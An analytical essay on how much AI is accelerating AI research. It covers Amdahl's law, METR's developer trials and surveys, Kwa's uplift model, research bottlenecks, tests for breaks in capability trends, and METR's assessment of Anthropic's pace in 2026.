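| 18 months | 23 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 11 months |

Halving design time from 18 months to 9 makes the whole project about 1.6 times as fast. If the faster design contains a fault that forces a second pass, the project takes 19 months and most of the speedup is lost. Since most chips now need at least one correction, an AI that finds more faults before tape-out could save as much time as one that draws circuits faster. Forecasts of AI that improves its own hardware have to include the months spent on fabrication and correction in every generation, whereas software improvements can go into use almost at once.

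### Acceleration over all of history

Some forecasters extrapolate from the whole history of technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that each technology helps people create the next, so the pace of progress grows exponentially. He estimated that the pace doubles every decade and that the 21st century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 20,460 over the century. Using each decade's starting rate gives half as much.

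Part of Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) does the same with 15 lists from different compilers. But people remember recent events in more detail. If a list had one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and one each from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps would shrink tenfold at every step. A compiler in the year 1500 who remembered history the same way would have drawn the same chart, and progress would have seemed about to explode then. Adding more lists doesn't remove this bias, because every compiler looks back from the present.

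Kurzweil's data on computing are stronger, since they measure how much computing $1,000 could buy. That amount doubled every three years in the early 20th century and every year by the century's end. William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. A single break gives much less reason than a smooth law of acceleration to expect another speedup at a predictable time.

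In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson looks for breaks of that kind in the size of the world economy. He writes that it doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial age. The growth rate rose about 280-fold with the move to farming and 60-fold with the move to industry. If another transition raised it by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

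Hanson's forecast is based on two transitions. The earliest output figures are mostly guesses about population, and in an earlier paper Hanson found that the data fitted either three or four growth modes, depending on how the modes combined. The sample also includes only changes that transformed the world economy, and leaves out technologies such as printing, steamships and electricity that didn't start a new growth mode. The series may suggest how large the next transition could be, but it can't show how likely a particular technology, such as AI, is to cause one.

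*Discontinuous Progress in History* (Grace, 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends for abrupt jumps and measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The group looked for trends likely to contain jumps and asked readers to suggest some, so the share of trends with a jump is probably much higher in its sample than among technologies in general.

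A technology can jump ahead without improving faster afterward. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was so large that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A forecast that extrapolated from that jump would have badly overestimated how fast ships would grow.

### A sudden rise in research labour

If AI takes over research, the amount of thinking could rise enormously while computing power for experiments grows slowly. The ideal comparison is a natural experiment in which outside events brought many more researchers into a field and left everything else the same. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, Tom Davidson said that few such cases exist with accurate measurements of the result, so nobody could be confident about the effect on AI progress.

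A reader of the published talk offered three candidates and asked Claude 3.5 to estimate how much each field had sped up.

| Case | New labour | Estimated speed-up of specific work | Estimated speed-up of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy project (from 2007) | Over 250,000 volunteers | 10–20 times | 2–3 times |
| Physicists and mathematicians in finance (1980s and 1990s) | Several thousand PhDs | 5–10 times | 3–5 times |
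| University computer science departments (1960s and 1970s) | Rapid growth in departments and graduates | 5–8 times | 3–4 times |

Davidson found the astronomy and finance cases useful but objected to the computer science case, because the departments probably gained computing power as well as people. Some of their work, such as proofs about algorithms, also required only thought, whereas AI research needs experiments. The objection about computing power arguably applies to finance too, since computers became far cheaper during the same twenty years.

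Galaxy Zoo comes closest to the ideal. Volunteers classified about 900,000 galaxies in less than a year, but they were working through a backlog of telescope images, and classification would have slowed once the images ran out. Davidson suggested that AI might similarly extract unused insights from the results of past experiments. That would produce a burst of progress, but it is unclear how long it could last.

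The speed-up figures are worth almost nothing as evidence. Davidson called them "completely made up", and proposed listing the achievements of each period and asking experts to compare them. The influx of labour was also small compared with what AI might supply. Davidson argued that a threefold gain from a mild influx would make a tenfold gain from a huge one more plausible, but this argument requires the threefold gain to be real.

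The same reader pointed to evidence in the other direction. Universities and open-source projects have, by the reader's guess, thousands of times as many contributors as the leading AI companies, yet they seem to make less progress on language models, presumably because they lack computing power. But computing power may not explain the whole difference, because the companies also pay for talent, coordinate their staff and keep many of their results secret.

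### Choosing a better analogy

An analogy is more useful if the earlier field had the same bottleneck as AI research. If engineers' time limits AI research, chip-design software and Goodyear's simulations are reasonable comparisons. If experiments limit it, drug discovery is closer, because drug companies could generate candidates cheaply but still had to wait for trials in patients. Before looking at any speed-up, a forecaster can check which bottleneck applies by finding out how AI researchers spend their time and what they wait for.

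A good analogy should also involve a similar change in inputs. AI researchers run on chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments or training, so adding AI labour can reduce another input to the same research. None of the three natural experiments involved this trade-off. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, for example, did not use up telescope time. The experiments may therefore overstate what AI labour can do with a fixed supply of chips.

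The cases differ even more in how much each improvement helps produce the next. A better tyre doesn't help to design another tyre. Faster chips can run better chip-design software, but each new generation has to be manufactured and, until recently, needed human designers at nearly every stage. An AI model that improves its own training software has a shorter feedback loop. Forecasts based on past tools may therefore underestimate how long an acceleration could last, even where they estimate its initial size fairly well.

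A forecaster should choose cases without regard to how they turned out. Goodyear became a case study because simulation worked, and Eroom's law became famous because the decline it describes was so striking. For a fairer sample, a forecaster could list the main design tools an industry adopted in one decade, including those engineers later abandoned, and compare development times before and after each was adopted. Many of the effects would probably be modest, and a collection of memorable examples is likely to omit those.

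## From faster tasks to faster research

AI could affect research as simulation affected tyre design or as mass screening affected drug discovery, depending on how much of the work it speeds up. The gains on single tasks can be very large. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The test also covers only one of the many tasks in a research project.

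### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes ten hours, and a tool makes half of the work ten times as fast. That half now takes 30 minutes, the other half still takes five hours, and the whole project is about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a tool speeds up a share p of the work, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), so a tool that speeds up half the work can at most double the pace. If it does that half ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.82. Making the tool a hundred times as fast raises this only to 1.98, while extending the tenfold tool to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3.

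AlphaEvolve is a Google system for improving algorithms. Language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones are used to generate further proposals. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in a kernel, a small routine that chips run repeatedly while training Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had cut the kernel's running time to zero, training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

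The same project produced a much larger gain in engineers' time. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, and with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments. But that gain, too, applies only to the time engineers spend optimising kernels.

### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but in practice they do more of whatever now takes less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The original day's work of four documents and four changes now takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.33, as in Amdahl's law. But if the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, the day's output is four documents and eight changes. That work would have taken 12 hours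 without AI, which suggests a speed-up of 1.5.

The gain in value lies between the two and depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of documents. For illustration, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. In a second case, a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour afterwards.

| Measure of uplift | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
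|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old mix of tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value produced | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time saved on the new mix of tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The more AI helps with one task, the more the measures differ. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering, which holds when people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. Under those conditions, Amdahl's law gives a lower bound on the gain, and asking workers how long today's work would have taken them without AI gives an upper bound.

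METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it take little effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. That is an enormous speed-up measured in time saved, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors, presumably because it considered other work more valuable.

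### From eight times the code to twice the research

Economists measure how readily people shift between two kinds of work by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code takes 1% less time to produce relative to other work, people raise the ratio of code to other output by σ%. When σ is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and Amdahl's law gives the exact gain. When σ is 1, they divide their time as before and get more code from the hours they spend coding. When σ is above 1, they move time into coding.

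Thomas Kwa of METR used this idea in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), which starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa wanted to know how much more research each person was producing, in the sense of how much faster everyone would have to work at everything to match the gain. If coding took a share β of research time before AI, and each hour of coding now yields g times as much, then:

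uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 1, this reduces to the increase in code raised to the power β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of people's estimates, so an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. For other values of σ, g can be calculated from the same eightfold increase.

| Elasticity σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
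|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so an eightfold rise in output requires a huge gain per hour, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend much more of their time coding, and a modest gain per hour is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4. For a much larger or smaller rise, the uplift would depend more on σ. Fixed proportions cannot produce an eightfold rise in this model, because researchers could use at most twice as much code even if writing it took no time.

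The result is less robust to changes in β, which Kwa holds fixed but acknowledges is quite uncertain. At a σ of 1, the uplift falls below 2 if coding took less than a third of researchers' time before AI, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the remaining work 1.3 times as fast, the central estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In a more cautious version of the model, AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, and the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers for whom a comparison was possible added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a central value of 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, which lowers the cautious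 model's uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that real output has grown about 2.5-fold. The square root of 2.5 is only about 1.6. On code length, Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so longer code can explain little of the rise to 8 times by mid-2026.

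The model also assumes that researchers write extra code only when doing so advances their research more than spending the time on something else. They may instead write it because coding has become more enjoyable, or because their employer tracks how much they write. Kwa allows for this and settles on about 2.5. Anthropic could test the main assumptions by having people rate the usefulness of a sample of its old and new code, and by reporting how much time its researchers spend coding.

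### Trials with software developers

A randomized trial assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI, so the two groups of tasks should otherwise be alike. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first such trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects they had known for five years on average. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

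The slowdown reflects older tools, since the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor and later tools can work alone for hours. It also comes from projects where the developers were already experts. Their misjudgment of their own speedup, by about 40 percentage points, remains more relevant because most current estimates of uplift come from asking people.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures only very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

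The main difficulty was selection. A growing number of developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one described avoiding any issue that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. Random assignment balances only the tasks that people submit, so the trial missed much of the work on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection problem worse.

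Developers had also begun to give a task to an agent and do something else while it worked, which made the hours per task hard to report. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and that the bias will grow as people rely more on AI. The original trial was expensive but produced a clear result. To repeat it now, METR would have to pay developers enough to give up today's tools.

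### What transcripts reveal

Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried an easier method on 5,305 session records from seven METR staff members who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the result by hand. Deng estimated the time people spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated manual time to time spent ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people.

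Deng treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on the staff's gains. The sample contains only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, and some would never have been worth doing by hand. One staff member reviewed eight finished pieces of code and judged that about 47% of the estimated manual time was for work nobody would have done without AI. The language model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, but Deng had only 34 human estimates for comparison.

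The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore be an important source of time savings. METR's trials could not measure these savings because developers did one task at a time. But parallel work may also include more low-value tasks.

Even an accurate speed-up for one task can imply different speed-ups for a whole job, depending on whether the task's share of time is measured before or after AI. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI at 4 times the old speed and four hours in meetings. This eight-hour day contains 20 hours of work by the old standard (4 × 4 + 4), so the total uplift is 2.5. If coding instead took half the day before AI, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of only 1.6. Both calculations are correct, but the first uses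 the new mix of tasks and the second uses the old one. Many published figures give a speed-up and a share of time without making clear which mix the share refers to.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are the easiest source of estimates and produce some of the highest figures. Anthropic asked 130 research staff about their output on projects they would have pursued anyway, and the median answer was about 4 times. METR (2026) suspects that respondents to such polls think instead of the tasks they now do with AI, and so overstate their productivity.

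METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median reported speedup was 3 times, but the medians on three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

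Those answers could still be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

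METR has been harsher about smaller company surveys. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the staff survey's size, framing, and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. It recommends that companies ask about value, survey more people, and prioritize answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from individual staff.

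The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. METR's trials timed individual tasks, Deng's ratios cover work given to a coding agent, and company polls rely on people imagining a month without AI. Most of this evidence for early 2026 is compatible with a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times. That range is less certain for the leading AI companies, whose staff use the newest models first and have more computing power to run them.

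### Computing power and waiting time

More productive researchers still need chips for their experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research rises with labour productivity to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires them to be about 3.5 times as productive. This may be why Anthropic estimated its own acceleration in April 2026 at well below a doubling, even if Kwa is right about its researchers' productivity.

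The exponents are a matter of judgement. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, the gain levels off much sooner than this formula implies.

Waiting for experiments to run also limits the speed-up. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program, five days to run and one day to analyse. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the whole cycle takes 5.3 days instead of eight, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. A researcher can start other experiments in the meantime, and OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). But those experiments have to share the same chips, and they can't run in parallel if each depends on the result of the last.

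### Choosing the problem

AI can already carry out a whole research project if people define it well. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

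Anthropic has also tested models' judgement within a project. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A judge model that was shown how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. Selecting moments where the researcher did poorly favoured the AI models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

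Anthropic argues that a large acceleration doesn't require better judgement, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share was 5% before AI and people keep doing this part, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its previous speed. If the share was 20%, the limit would be 5 times. But the share of hours understates the importance of choosing well, because a poor choice of problem wastes all the work that follows from it.

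Checking work can also become the slow step. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code, and that its staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue.

### Bottlenecks outside AI research

Other sciences rely more on physical experiments, so the same AI may speed them up less. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), models AI's effect on research using the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones's central assumption about bottlenecks is equivalent to a σ of 0.5 in Kwa's formula.

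AI would speed up research much more by taking over human tasks than by improving machines and other non-labour inputs, which account for about a third of research spending. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, progress per dollar would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do this for only half of them, because the rest are things like telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings, progress per dollar would be 1.44 times as fast.

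| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up, with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires automating slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, no matter how productive the machines are. Above that threshold, the productivity required falls quickly as more tasks are automated. Machines need to become about 100 times as productive if 60% of tasks are automated, but only about 10 times if 80% are.

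Jones's assumption about bottlenecks comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which examined how teams' output varied with their members. The assumption may not carry over from people to machines. With weaker bottlenecks (a σ of two-thirds), the figure of 2.25 becomes 3.4. As a simpler argument for bottlenecks, Jones notes that computers do in a minute calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

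Surveys of scientists suggest that AI is already changing which steps of research are slow. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research. If they now do in 40 hours what used to take 47, they work about 1.2 times as fast. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu.

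We would expect a growing backlog if AI speeds up producing ideas more than testing them. The backlog could also mean that scientists have become more ambitious, and both it and the hours are self-reported. Data on actual use are consistent with the first explanation, however. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT. They found that reading and writing, neither of which produces new measurements, accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

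A long backlog of hypotheses matters less if scientists choose the right ones to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* proposes choosing them by plausibility, cost, and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. An AI that chose well could increase the number of discoveries even if laboratories ran no more experiments. As in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, better selection may help more than a larger supply of ideas.

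## Testing whether AI progress has already sped up

Estimating the pace of research from researchers' uplift requires assumptions about computing power, waiting time and bottlenecks. A more direct approach is to test the output of research for a trend break, a point after which a measure of AI progress grows at a lastingly different rate. Researchers have found several breaks since 2024 but disagree about how much AI's help with research contributed to them.

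### How to test for a break

The basic test fits two curves to the same scores. One is a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is the date and b is the yearly gain. The other is a line with a bend at some date t*:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − t*)

Before t* the last term is zero and the slope is b. After t* the slope is b + d, so the acceleration factor is (b + d)/b. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as the time horizon, analysts fit the logarithm.

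The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight line, because the two are identical when d is zero. Analysts therefore need a rule for how much better it has to fit, and a common one is the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The bend adds two parameters, d and t*, so it has to cut the sum of squared errors by about a third with 13 data points, or about 15% with 50. The rule assumes that errors are independent, but in Farmer and Lafond's data on older technologies, a fast year tended to follow another fast year, and a run of fast years can look like a bend.

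A stricter test is to fit both curves to the scores of models released before a certain date, use each curve to predict the later scores, and compare the errors. The analyst then adds the next model to the fit and repeats the comparison. A curve whose bend only fits noise will usually give poor predictions.

Choosing the break date after looking at the chart makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an analyst tests ten dates, each with a 5% chance of showing a break that isn't there. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

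The choice of break date can also change the size of the estimated speedup. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried several break dates on the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, though this estimate is based on two months of data.

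A one-time jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a score that rises by 15 points a year jumps by 7 points and then continues to rise by 15 a year. After one year it has gained 22 points, which looks like growth about 1.5 times as fast. After three years it has gained 52 points, or about 17 a year, and the apparent acceleration has almost gone. With only a few months of data after the jump, the two are very hard to tell apart.

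### The break of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran the held-out test on four measures, with most data starting in 2023 or later. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent launches don't look like faster progress.

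The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

However, several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well as two straight lines. Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once and then held its new pace, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up. The data could not distinguish between these forecasts, although they diverge enormously within a few years.

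The slope also depends heavily on a few individual models. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI scores of non-reasoning models grew by 6 points a year. A line from OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, rises by about 12.8 points a year, or 2.1 times the non-reasoning rate. If the line starts at o1, released three months after o1-mini, it rises by about 9.5 points a year, or 1.6 times the non-reasoning rate.

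WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such settings. The acceleration seen elsewhere may therefore have been limited to work that developers had concentrated on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

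The three positive results are not independent. All of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and they rank many of the same models. If developers trained hard on that type of task, all three would show a speedup even if AI's other abilities had not sped up.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that the time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October 2024. April is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either the estimated date is somewhat early or the change began before reasoning models appeared. Developers may already have been expanding reinforcement learning in models they did not market as reasoning models.

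### How far to trust the time horizon

The time horizon doubled about every seven months in METR's original analysis. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is a doubling every 3.6 months, almost twice as fast as before. That is a larger change than Epoch AI's 40%, partly because the two comparisons use different starting periods.

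Critics examine this measure closely because so many forecasts start from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Most of the measure's known faults affect the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for error in the human times. METR's averages leave out failed attempts, and some tasks had no successful human attempt. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't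 change how fast they grow.

An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the time horizon trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one.

Recent horizons are also the least certain. Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), explains that the results have become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve most of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A correction of that size has little effect on a trend over several years, but it matters much more for a claimed break in the trend within the last few months. For example, if a horizon doubles six times in two years, cutting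 the final value by 20% lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.2.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) calls for many more tasks of between 16 hours and five days. It also objects that METR did not test models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that many engineers use, and so would miss gains from better scaffolds. METR's list of *Notes* partly answers this objection with a February 2026 measurement that used both agents. The same list includes a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the tests in a popular benchmark. If that share stays constant, it lowers the level of useful ability but does not affect the growth rate. Part of the acceleration is not real, however, if agents are improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code.

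Some of the fast growth around the 2024 break may come from models crossing the nearly flat stretch that Fithian found in the time-horizon scale, between 2 and 30 minutes. But that stretch cannot explain why the horizon kept growing fast after February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about 50 minutes. Growth since then has been on the steeper part of the scale, where each doubling takes more real improvement.

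### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

Industry-wide scores can't show what caused a break in them, so METR studied one company, Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The study took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

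METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of its growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier period:

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
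| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about METR's main analysis. The wider range covers the results METR gets when it changes that analysis, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. METR suggests the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

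The result also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was the same before and after it. With the internal models included, that argument no longer fits the data, and the estimate rises from Anthropic's published figure of roughly 1.7 to 1.9. Such a series needs to date all models by the same rule. If it dates older models from their launch and newer ones from the day staff could use them, the recent part of the line will be too steep.

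Even with the internal models, part of the gain may come from a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the data quite well. This fit reflects one person's choice of lines and excludes the Sonnet models. A factor of 1.63 is still a substantial acceleration, but extrapolating from it instead of 1.9 gives noticeably less progress over the following year.

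METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Anthropic's safety policy makes two comparisons, one of which is between the actual pace and the pace without AI. By that comparison, AI had not quite doubled the pace. The gain for individual researchers would have to be much larger than 1.7, since their labour is only one input.

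The cause may also have changed over time. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

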